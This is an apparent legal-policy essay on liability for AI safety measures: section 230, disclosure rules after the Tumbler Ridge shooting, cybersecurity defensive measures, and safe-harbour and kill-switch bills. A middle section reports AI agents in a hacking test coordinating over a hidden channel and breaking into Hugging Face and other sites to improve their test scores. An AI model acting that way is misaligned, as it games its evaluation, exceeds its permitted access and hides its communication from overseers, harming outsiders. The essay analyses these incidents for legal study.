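No appeals court appears to have decided whether part (A) covers a generative model's own refusals. A judge could read the text literally to cover them, since it doesn't require the material to exist beforehand or to come from a third party. But Congress wrote it in 1996 to encourage services to screen what other people posted, so a judge could also conclude that declining to write an answer is an ordinary business decision that needs no special protection. The narrower reading seems better to me than stretching "restrict access" to answers nobody has written, though the broad wording gives the literal reading some support.

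*Enigma* also makes the hidden limit on AI development look riskier for Anthropic than the biology filter. A pharmacologist blocked by the biology filter would struggle to describe it as an attack on a competitor. A rival AI developer who unknowingly received limited help could argue that Anthropic was using safety as a pretext to hold back competition. Anthropic would reply that it wanted to slow dangerous work by irresponsible developers. Under *Enigma*, Anthropic could not use section 230 to get the case dismissed early if the rival plausibly alleged a commercial motive. It could still rely on its terms of service, so the question has mattered less in practice than it otherwise might.

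## Who answers when an AI company's safety measures harm outsiders?

Unlike users who lose access to a model, outsiders have not accepted the company's terms of service, so those terms do not limit what they can claim. An outsider might be the owner of a server that a model breaks into or the victim of a violent user. These people must rely on the general law, which treats a safety test that goes wrong very differently from a failure to warn.

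### Tests that reach other people's computers

AI developers test whether their models can hack to decide what safeguards the models need. In July 2026, one of these tests at OpenAI ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the account in a later lawsuit. In that account, about 1,200 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks through other software, communicated over a hidden channel. About 700 of them took part in the break-in, looking for data that would help them score better on the test.

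OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking. This makes sense in a test, since the filters would hide what the model can do, but it leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for outsiders. According to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026), some security researchers blamed that isolation, suspecting that somebody had set up the environment wrongly.

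OpenAI's agents also attacked Australian government websites and RubyGems, a site that distributes code to programmers. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that software one model had published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving. Most are probably much less serious than a break-in.

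One company's safety test had caused the damage, but Hugging Face had to investigate and contain the attack. Safety filters in commercial AI tools blocked its requests for help analysing the code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions.

Hugging Face has the clearest claim against OpenAI but has not brought it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. He instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power to develop defences. When Jacobs wrote, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, according to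 Axios.

The first lawsuit came from a non-profit that the agents had not attacked. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law. It asked for a court order but not damages, which private plaintiffs cannot obtain under that law. LASST argues that it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

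The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. The law already forbids this, but a judge can punish a company much more quickly for disobeying an order than for breaking the law. Because of the word "knowingly", the order could still fail to cover another accident. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hoped an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

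### Does a safety purpose excuse a break-in?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not private safety testing. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, meaning people who look for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. That policy doesn't stop a victim from suing, and it would be hard to apply to AI agents that entered a stranger's servers to improve their test scores.

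OpenAI's better defence is that it didn't intend the break-in. The federal Act requires intentional access, and it bars private lawsuits over negligently designed software. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking, requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. OpenAI meant to run the test, but nobody has shown that its staff intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

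LASST alleges that the AI agents knew they had no permission, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It also cites AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. The law leaves other defences available and does not obviously make an AI agent's knowledge attributable to the company. If an employee knowingly broke in as part of the job, a court could usually attribute that knowledge to the employer, but no settled rule does the same for software.

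Wilful blindness may be the more promising argument, and it gets stronger with each incident. The attack on RubyGems happened in May but came to light only after July, so it matters what OpenAI's staff knew about it when they started the July test. A developer that ran a similar test the same way today could hardly claim to be surprised by an escape.

Negligence law gives weight to a safety purpose, but the value of an activity rarely excuses skipping a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a developer could avoid $75,000 of expected harm from escapes by spending another $50,000 on isolating a hacking test. If it skips that work, it is negligent, however valuable the test is.

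Outsiders may still struggle to recover, because most of them lose only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover purely financial losses for negligence. A firm that lost a day's work because Hugging Face was busy containing an attack would probably fail for the same reason. Hugging Face itself has a stronger claim, because the agents entered its servers. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court held that interfering with a computer system is a trespass only if it damages the system or impairs its working, so copying files alone might not qualify.

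A plaintiff could instead ask a court to treat these tests like blasting and apply strict liability, which courts reserve mainly for activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Negligence is the right standard if the agents got out because the environment was misconfigured, since ordinary care would have kept them in. The comparison with blasting becomes much stronger if capable agents turn out to escape from well-built environments too. Strict liability would also suit a developer better than it suits the burn contractor, since the developer earns money from the model it is testing and can usually afford to pay for the damage.

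### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 25 people were injured. WTOP's *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June over discussions of violence against other people. The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. It disclosed this to the public only after the shootings.

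British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the company's reviewers considered the shooter a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that its leaders declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" of a "credible and imminent" threat. The shooter then used a second account. The province wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a new school, among other costs. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 further claims from survivors and families.

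Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, and Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the company has committed to notifying authorities about credible threats. The apology doesn't settle whether OpenAI was legally required to report. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company has refused to give the province the shooter's chats, so outsiders cannot yet judge how clear the warning was.

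The plaintiffs' first difficulty is that people generally have no legal duty to control a stranger or to warn others about one. The lawsuits partly avoid this by also alleging that ChatGPT itself was unsafe. British Columbia claims that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thinking, which would mean OpenAI contributed to the danger as well as observing it.

The other way around the rule is to argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it began reviewing dangerous accounts. Under section 324A of the Restatement, people who undertake services that they should recognise as necessary to protect someone else can owe that person damages if they perform the services carelessly. This applies only if the carelessness made the danger worse, they had taken over somebody else's duty, or people relied on them. The families of Tumbler Ridge did not know about the reviews, so they could not have relied on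 them. Banning the account left the town in about the same danger as if OpenAI had never reviewed it.

Unless the law also requires some monitoring, a victory for the plaintiffs on this point would give companies a reason to monitor users less, because they would be liable for what they find. OpenAI faces these claims partly because its systems flagged the account and its staff read the chats. A company that never looked at its users' conversations would have had no warning to act on.

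### When a company may report a user

American privacy law restricts such reports, but it allows more of them than companies sometimes suggest. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when online services can disclose their customers' communications. Under section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, however, a provider may give the contents of messages to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay.

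A mistaken report does not break this rule if the company's belief was honest. The exception allows disclosure but doesn't require it, so staying silent doesn't break the rule either. It covers disclosing the contents of messages only to government bodies, so a company can use it to send a suicidal teenager's messages to the police, but not to the teenager's parents.

The wording may help to explain OpenAI's threshold, since "credible and imminent" is close to an emergency that requires disclosure without delay. That standard works for someone loading a gun, but poorly for someone who describes shootings in June and might act the following winter. The sudden-emergency doctrine has the same weakness.

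The exception also fits Canadian police badly. The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body, so on its face the exception does not cover sending chats directly to the Mounted Police. OpenAI may have had other routes:

- The restrictions on disclosing names, addresses and similar account records apply only to disclosure to governmental entities as the Act defines them. OpenAI could apparently have given Canadian police the shooter's name without the chats.
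- The Act allows disclosure with a user's consent. British Columbia points out that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 let OpenAI share personal data with authorities to protect the public.
- It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots at all, since Congress wrote it for email and data storage.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses has an emergency exception that lets a company disclose personal information to anyone who needs it because of a threat to a person's life, health or security. The company must inform the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. This helps people who are reported by mistake, because they can't correct a report they don't know about.

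### Child-abuse reports and therapists

The law is much firmer about child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of title 18, an online provider that knows of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Providers do not have to search for it. In return, section 2258B protects a provider from civil claims and criminal charges arising from these reports, even if it was careless, unless it committed intentional misconduct, acted with malice or for an unrelated purpose, or recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of physical injury.

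The protection can hurt people who are wrongly reported. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures, closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. Section 2258B would make it very hard for someone in his position to sue over the report.

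Therapists have a duty similar to the one the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want courts to impose on AI companies. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim.

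California's legislature later narrowed this liability. A therapist is liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. The law does not expressly protect a therapist who reports something vaguer. Some other states protect any disclosure made in good faith.

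The Texas Supreme Court refused to impose a duty to warn on therapists in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), partly out of concern about mistaken reports. State law allowed therapists to disclose threats but at the time did not shield those who did so in good faith. A duty would have exposed therapists to lawsuits whether they spoke or kept quiet. Legislators who create a duty to report should therefore also protect people who make honest mistakes.

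| Rule | Must the holder of the information report? | Who can receive the report | Is an honest but careless report protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2702, emergencies | No | American government bodies | Yes, if the company believed in good faith that there was an emergency |
| Sections 2258A and 2258B, child abuse | Yes, once it knows | The national clearing house | Yes |
| California's therapist statute | Yes, for a serious threat to an identifiable victim | The victim and the police | Only if the threat meets the statute's description |
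| Canada's emergency exception | No | Anyone who needs the information because of the emergency | The statute allows the disclosure but does not grant immunity |

Unlike a therapist, an AI company has never met its users and may have hundreds of millions of them. Even the Californian rule might not have required a report in the Tumbler Ridge case. The published accounts describe scenarios involving gun violence but don't mention the shooter naming a victim or a school.

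### What mistaken reports would cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company reviews 100,000 accounts flagged for violence each year, and 20 of the users are planning an attack. Its reviewers refer 18 of those 20 to the police, but also wrongly refer 1 per cent of the others. The police receive about 1,000 reports about harmless people and 18 about dangerous ones, so about 98 per cent of the reports are mistaken even though the reviewers are very accurate.

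I think most people would accept 1,000 unnecessary inquiries if the police prevented just two of the attacks. But the burden falls on those 1,000 users, some of whom were writing fiction or describing their own fears, and visits by armed officers occasionally end badly. Users who expect a visit may also stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent or suicidal thoughts. Adevărul's *ChatGPT ar trebui să citească și să analizeze conversațiile referitoare la violență* interprets the province's position as requiring an AI company to monitor every user's conversations, which would greatly increase the number of flagged accounts.

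Careless reports already have considerable legal protection. In California, statements to the police are generally immune from defamation claims unless the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. With the good-faith rule in section 2702 as well, an American company that reports an honest suspicion to American police faces little legal risk. New immunity would therefore probably change few decisions about such reports. It would help more to have clear rules on when to report threats that are serious but not immediate, and on what a company can tell police abroad.

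### Defending a network without harming somebody else's

The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some private action on computer networks. It allows a company to monitor its own systems, share information about threats and operate "defensive measures", which are steps that detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows a company to apply a defensive measure to its own systems, but to another organisation's only with that organisation's written consent.

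The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) excludes from "defensive measure" anything that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system whose owner has not consented. A company can block traffic from a suspicious server, even if this inconveniences an innocent customer who uses it, but cannot break into the server to delete stolen files, however small the damage, because that involves unauthorised access. Attackers often work through computers that belong to unsuspecting people, so a counter-attack could easily damage the wrong machine.

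Even permitted defensive measures get less protection than the Act's other activities. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss claims over monitoring systems and sharing threat information in accordance with the Act, but Congress deliberately left out operating a defensive measure. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Congress enacts major cybersecurity legislation*, likewise describes liability protection for monitoring and sharing but only authorisation for defensive measures. A company whose filter accidentally shut down a supplier's ordering system could cite the authorisation as a defence to some charges but could not count on an early dismissal.

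Anthropic may know better than anyone how to remove the software that its escaped model spread to 15 systems, but the Act would not authorise it to access those computers without their owners' consent, and the hacking laws contain no exception for cleanup. The Act leaves existing defences in place, so necessity might excuse someone who removed a program that was about to do serious damage, but under *Vincent v. Lake Erie* that person would have to pay for any harm they caused. It is also uncertain whether necessity is a defence to a claim under a hacking statute.

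The government has a safer procedure, which is to get a judge's approval first, much as a federal coordinator approves the use of dispersant on an oil spill. In April 2021 a court allowed the FBI to remove malicious programs from hundreds of private computers in the United States without asking the owners first. The FBI then tried to notify them. Getting a warrant takes time, though, and an AI agent can spread in minutes. Getting owners' consent beforehand, for instance in the terms on which companies share code, might work faster.

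Sharing information is easier, because the Act's definition of a threat does not require a human attacker and is broad enough to include the actions of an AI agent. Developers could therefore warn each other about an escape without breaching antitrust law. They would have to remove personal information that they knew was unrelated to the threat. The Act imposes no duty to share, or to warn anyone after receiving information, so a developer that learned of a danger to an outsider and kept quiet would not be liable under it.

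The definition probably has at least one gap. It leaves out actions that only violate consumer terms of service, which might exclude some attempts to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions probably cover much of what AI requires, but Congress should add such copying explicitly.

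### Whether the 2015 Act is still in force

In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on the 11th. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short-term funding bills. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a post on a small blog, reports two lapses.

Long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader began the process of passing a package that might include the defence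 bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*), but its text was not yet public.

The lapses in protection are a rough test of whether it changes behaviour. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, although he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protection each time. Still, his impression fits the evidence from prescribed fire, where habits and local reputation seemed to matter at least as much as the chance of a lawsuit. Companies that already trust one another may keep sharing without a statute, but a newcomer's lawyers are more likely to worry about another lapse.

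## Should AI safety measures have a safe harbour, and on what terms?

Several legislators have proposed liability protection for AI companies, but nearly all of it would excuse harm done by a model if the developer had published safety plans or passed an audit. A safe harbour for safety measures would excuse harm done by the measure itself, as when a company withdraws a dangerous model and a hospital loses a tool it relied on. The oil-spill clause is this kind of safe harbour, because it covers crews that clean up under federal directions. An oil-spill law modelled on most of the AI proposals would instead excuse BP for the spill if BP had published a good drilling manual.

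The two kinds of protection can push a developer in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gets an ambiguous warning about one of its models. Leaving the model on for another day carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $5 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $5 million. Withdrawing it tonight would do $1 million of expected harm to people who depend on it. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay, assuming victims are fully compensated unless the law excuses the harm.

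| Harm that the law excuses | Expected damages if the model stays on | Expected damages if the developer withdraws it | What a developer that considers only damages does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $1 million | Withdraws it |
| Harm done by the model | 0 | $1 million | Leaves it on |
| Harm done by the withdrawal | $5 million | 0 | Withdraws it |
| Both | 0 | 0 | Leaves it on and keeps the sales |

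If a safe harbour covers only harm caused by the model, a developer faces more liability for withdrawing the model than for leaving it in use. Actual bills reduce this problem, because a developer that knows of a serious danger and does nothing may be reckless, and recklessness usually forfeits the protection. The problem is therefore worst when the warning is ambiguous, as early warnings often are.

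If the developer is liable both for harm caused by withdrawing the model and for a disaster caused by leaving it in use, it will withdraw the model even without a safe harbour. A safe harbour for withdrawals starts to matter when the developer, like the company with the pressurised tank, could not pay for the disaster in full.

### Bills that excuse harm done by a model

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 is the plainest example of a safe harbour. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Under the bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical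 harm means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from something a model does without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

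Oddly, under these thresholds, victims can sue for carelessness under ordinary law when a model's conduct seriously injures 99 people, but have to prove recklessness when it seriously injures 100. The likely reason is that only the largest claims could bankrupt a developer, but those claims also involve the most victims.

The conditions are easy to meet. A developer has to describe its tests, risk thresholds and precautions, but the bill sets no standard for them and no official has to approve them. Idaho's utilities, by contrast, need a regulator's approval for their wildfire plans. The bill requires the developer to have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that stopped monitoring afterwards might keep its protection. The publication duties also don't apply if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially from one it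 has evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

SB 3444 would not help a developer sued over a withdrawal, because a hospital that loses its software has not suffered a weapons attack or a crime. It might apply to a hacking test that escaped, since the break-in would be a crime if a person did it, but only if the damage reached the bill's threshold. Its conditions concern released models, though, and developers run many of these tests before release.

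The bill has stalled in the Illinois Senate, which set and extended its committee deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the day the last extension ran out (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Experts had already told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. In a WIRED interview carried by Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposes the bill, cited a poll in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question was broader than the bill, which would leave developers liable for recklessness and for smaller disasters. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

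The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, concerns everyday mistakes. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would make developers immune from civil liability for errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it for a client. Its conditions are stricter than those in Illinois. The developer must:

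- publish a description of the model's training data, tests and limitations, and the instructions that shape its behaviour, including the ones hidden from users;
- give written reasons for anything it withholds, which can only be trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- tell professionals about the product's known failures;
- update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure.

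The immunity does not apply in cases of recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill does not protect the professional, so a patient harmed by a wrong dose would have to sue the doctor.

The RISE Act might protect some safety measures by accident. Its definition of an error includes a "material omission" that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. If a filter blocks a doctor's question about a drug overdose, the developer could argue that the missing answer is such an omission. The argument is weaker when a developer withdraws a product, because the immunity covers errors that occur while a professional is using the product.

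### What was left of California's SB 813

California's SB 813 began as a similar exchange. It would have let private organisations certify AI models. In 2025, the law firm Pillsbury described the developer's reward as an affirmative defence against certain claims. Another early version offered a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

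The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), kept neither protection. It has the state designate expert auditors called independent verification organisations. Using one is voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from developing, modifying or using an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The audit provision probably changes little, because American courts already tend to let juries hear whether a defendant followed recognised safety standards. Failing to meet one of the state's standards does not by itself make anyone liable.

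A filter update is arguably a "modification", so a developer sued over a bad update could cite an audit in its defence. A plaintiff could presumably cite the same audit if the auditor had warned that customers would have no fallback. Neither is likely soon, because although the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state has until January 2028 to write the rules for choosing auditors.

### A bill for strict liability

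The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that is nearly the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, like blasting, and impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. The thresholds include 100 deaths, substantial injury to 500 people and more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. A disaster that killed 100 people could therefore be among the easiest to sue over under this act, while SB 3444 could make suing almost impossible.

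Every developer that contributed to the model could owe the whole loss and then seek contributions from the others. A company that released a model's weights, the files needed to run it, would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Developers could not argue in their defence that the AI had acted on its own. California has barred that defence since January 2026, according to EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup*. Terms of service could not limit claims under the Act, and developers could not make customers reimburse them. Customers such as hospitals would be exempt from strict liability but could still face other claims.

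The bill would give developers strong reason to withdraw a model that looked dangerous, but its definition of catastrophic harm could make them liable for doing so. The definition includes a significant disruption of critical infrastructure "caused by an AI model", and a large hospital network might count as critical infrastructure. If a developer abruptly switched off a model that such a network relied on, a patient's lawyer could argue that the model's withdrawal had caused the disruption. The more natural reading is that the company's decision caused it. But if a court accepted the argument, the developer would be strictly liable whether it withdrew the model or left it running. Adding a sentence to the bill could settle whether shutdowns are covered.

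### Orders to shut down, and an antitrust exemption

Congress has been considering who can force a developer to withdraw a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government used export controls in June 2026 to block access to Anthropic's new models. Representative Ted Lieu called this a "blunt trade instrument" that left no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

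The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a proportionate response after a serious incident, from slowing a model down to shutting it off. Companies that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. The developer would have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether customers could move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. These provisions address the needs of people who depend on a model more than most AI bills do, but the bill gives a developer that obeys an order no protection from lawsuits.

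The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The summary mentions no liability protection for developers. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

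A developer that obeyed such an order would probably have a decent defence anyway. It could rely on contract law if its customers sued, and on Judge Barbier's reasoning about the clean-up companies if anyone else did. A patient's lawyer would cite *Winkler*, which BP lost, but neither the Kill Switch Act nor the summary of the FRONTIER Act contains a sentence like the one that made BP liable.

Two of these proposals come closest to protecting a safety measure itself. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan included a liability shield for the outside auditors who would assess developers, according to *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the later bill, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the government within 72 hours. A shield could protect the auditor if the alarm proved false, but the summary of the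 later bill doesn't mention one.

Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), offered in June 2026, would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use or training of AI to reduce serious security risks. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors to restrict supply together. The companies would first have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission of the specific risk and the planned restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for safety, apart from insubstantial other uses.

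This is a true safe harbour for a safety measure, but it covers only antitrust law. A patient hurt by a joint withdrawal could still sue for negligence, and none of the proposals described here would protect a developer from that claim.

### Would a safe harbour speed up shutdowns?

The case for protecting model withdrawals is much like the case for protecting controlled burns. If a withdrawal works, a jury can see the injured patient but not the disaster that was avoided. The developer may have had to decide within an hour on poor evidence, and its lawyers have a professional reason to ask for more time. The same argument applies to warnings, because a company that tells hospitals its model may have recommended wrong doses also identifies itself to affected patients as a potential defendant.

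In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already stops plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that the defendant was negligent beforehand, so a withdrawal after an accident does not count as an admission of fault. Many states have similar rules. But the rule does not protect a developer whose fix hurts somebody. Many courts also do not extend it to the internal investigation behind the fix, so a developer may hesitate to write down what it finds.

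Supporters of a safe harbour lack a well-documented case of a developer leaving a dangerous model running because it feared being sued for withdrawing it. OpenAI paused tool use for its most capable models in September without a safe harbour, though its terms of service presumably made that easier.

Lost sales are probably a bigger deterrent than damages. Suppose the model in the example earns $10 million a day. Withdrawing it for a day would cost $11 million, including $1 million in liability, while leaving it on would cost $5 million in expected damages, so a developer that considers only money would leave it on. A safe harbour would reduce the cost of withdrawal to $10 million, which would not change that decision. A disaster would also damage the developer's reputation, and that risk might persuade it to withdraw the model, but the fear of permanently losing customers to a rival might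 persuade it not to. The power to order a shutdown works regardless of what the developer stands to lose.

Future laws could strengthen the case for protection. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would weaken developers' two main defences against customers, their contracts and the rule limiting claims for purely financial loss. It would bar the enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, allow claims for financial harm caused by AI systems, and repeal section 230.

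A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers. Two more bills would create claims against operators and developers of AI agents over hacking, which could include safety tests that escape containment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November, so some of these ideas may advance. If Congress makes it much easier to sue AI companies, it should also decide whether a company that withdraws a model for safety is liable on the same terms as one that leaves a dangerous model running.

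### Why protect the company that made the danger?

Opponents can point out that the developer built the dangerous model and sold it. Congress refused to protect BP in the same position. Like the operator with the unserviced valve, a developer that can withdraw models without liability also has less reason to test them properly before release.

The best reply is that often only the developer can switch the model off, and the law can punish a careless release separately, as it can punish a ship's captain for careless navigation. Lost sales also weaken the objection about testing. A developer that loses $10 million a day while its model is withdrawn already has a strong reason to find problems early, and another $1 million in damages adds little. But this also weakens the argument for the safe harbour. If damages are small compared with lost sales, protection won't change developers' behaviour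 much in either direction and will mainly decide who bears the loss.

Opponents of a safe harbour say that developers already limit their liability to customers by contract. The Future of Life Institute goes further and asserts that developers routinely pass liability to businesses that have little ability to test the models, although its bill cites no contracts as evidence. If customers' claims are already weak, a safe harbour would mostly defeat claims by people who never signed anything, such as patients. Supporters can fairly answer that developers cannot predict or limit these claims in advance, but an insurer can absorb an unpredictable loss better than a patient can.

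Opponents also worry, reasonably, that companies will call commercial decisions safety measures. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, Anthropic's hidden limit on AI development work and its bans on unofficial coding tools could all be described as safety measures, and all had possible commercial motives. Supporters would require the developer to record its reasons at the time and prove a safety purpose, as Latta's amendment does. This would catch crude pretexts but would be less effective when a company had both safety and commercial motives, because the developer writes the record and chooses which evidence to include.

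### One withdrawal under three rules

A hospital uses a model to watch patients' records overnight for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At 11 p.m. on a Friday, the developer finds signs that the same model is helping somebody plan an attack, and it cuts off every customer at once. The nurses go back to checking by hand and notice one patient's sepsis four hours late, and she survives but loses a foot.

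As in the earlier example, running the model for another day carries $5 million of expected harm and withdrawing it abruptly carries $1 million, here all to patients across many hospitals. Suppose the developer could have kept an older model on standby for the hospitals for $200,000, which would have cut the expected harm to patients to $100,000. The standby model would have been well worth its cost. The hospitals could have prepared too, and TechTarget advises executives who buy AI systems to cover such interruptions in their contracts.

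Under full immunity, the developer withdraws the model at once, which is what everyone outside the hospital wants. It has no legal reason to pay for the standby, so it probably doesn't. The patient can sue the hospital if its backup was careless. If the nurses did everything reasonable, she and her insurer bear the loss, even if the developer ignored the hospitals for hours after deciding to withdraw.

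Under a **gross negligence standard with notice and logging**, the developer is protected from claims of ordinary carelessness if it warns customers as soon as practicable, records its evidence and the alternatives it considered, and sends the record to an official within two working days. The two-day deadline comes from the Clean Air Act defence. A warning at 11.05 p.m. lets the hospital call in another nurse, who might notice the sepsis one hour late instead of four and save the patient's foot. The rule has to allow some delay in warning customers, because telling all of them could also alert the attacker.

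If the developer sends no warning, ordinary negligence law applies. The patient may have a claim, but she has to show that the developer owed her a duty, perhaps because the hospital relied on the model. If the developer warns everyone but never arranged a standby, it has probably been only careless, so she gets nothing. Legislators could fix this by making a standby for hospitals another condition, like the requirement for an extra crew at a burn.

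The logging duty makes it harder to disguise a commercial decision, but plaintiffs could also use the log as evidence. A developer that had ignored two earlier warnings might prefer to keep no record and face ordinary negligence claims. The duty would work better if the law also fined developers for not keeping a record.

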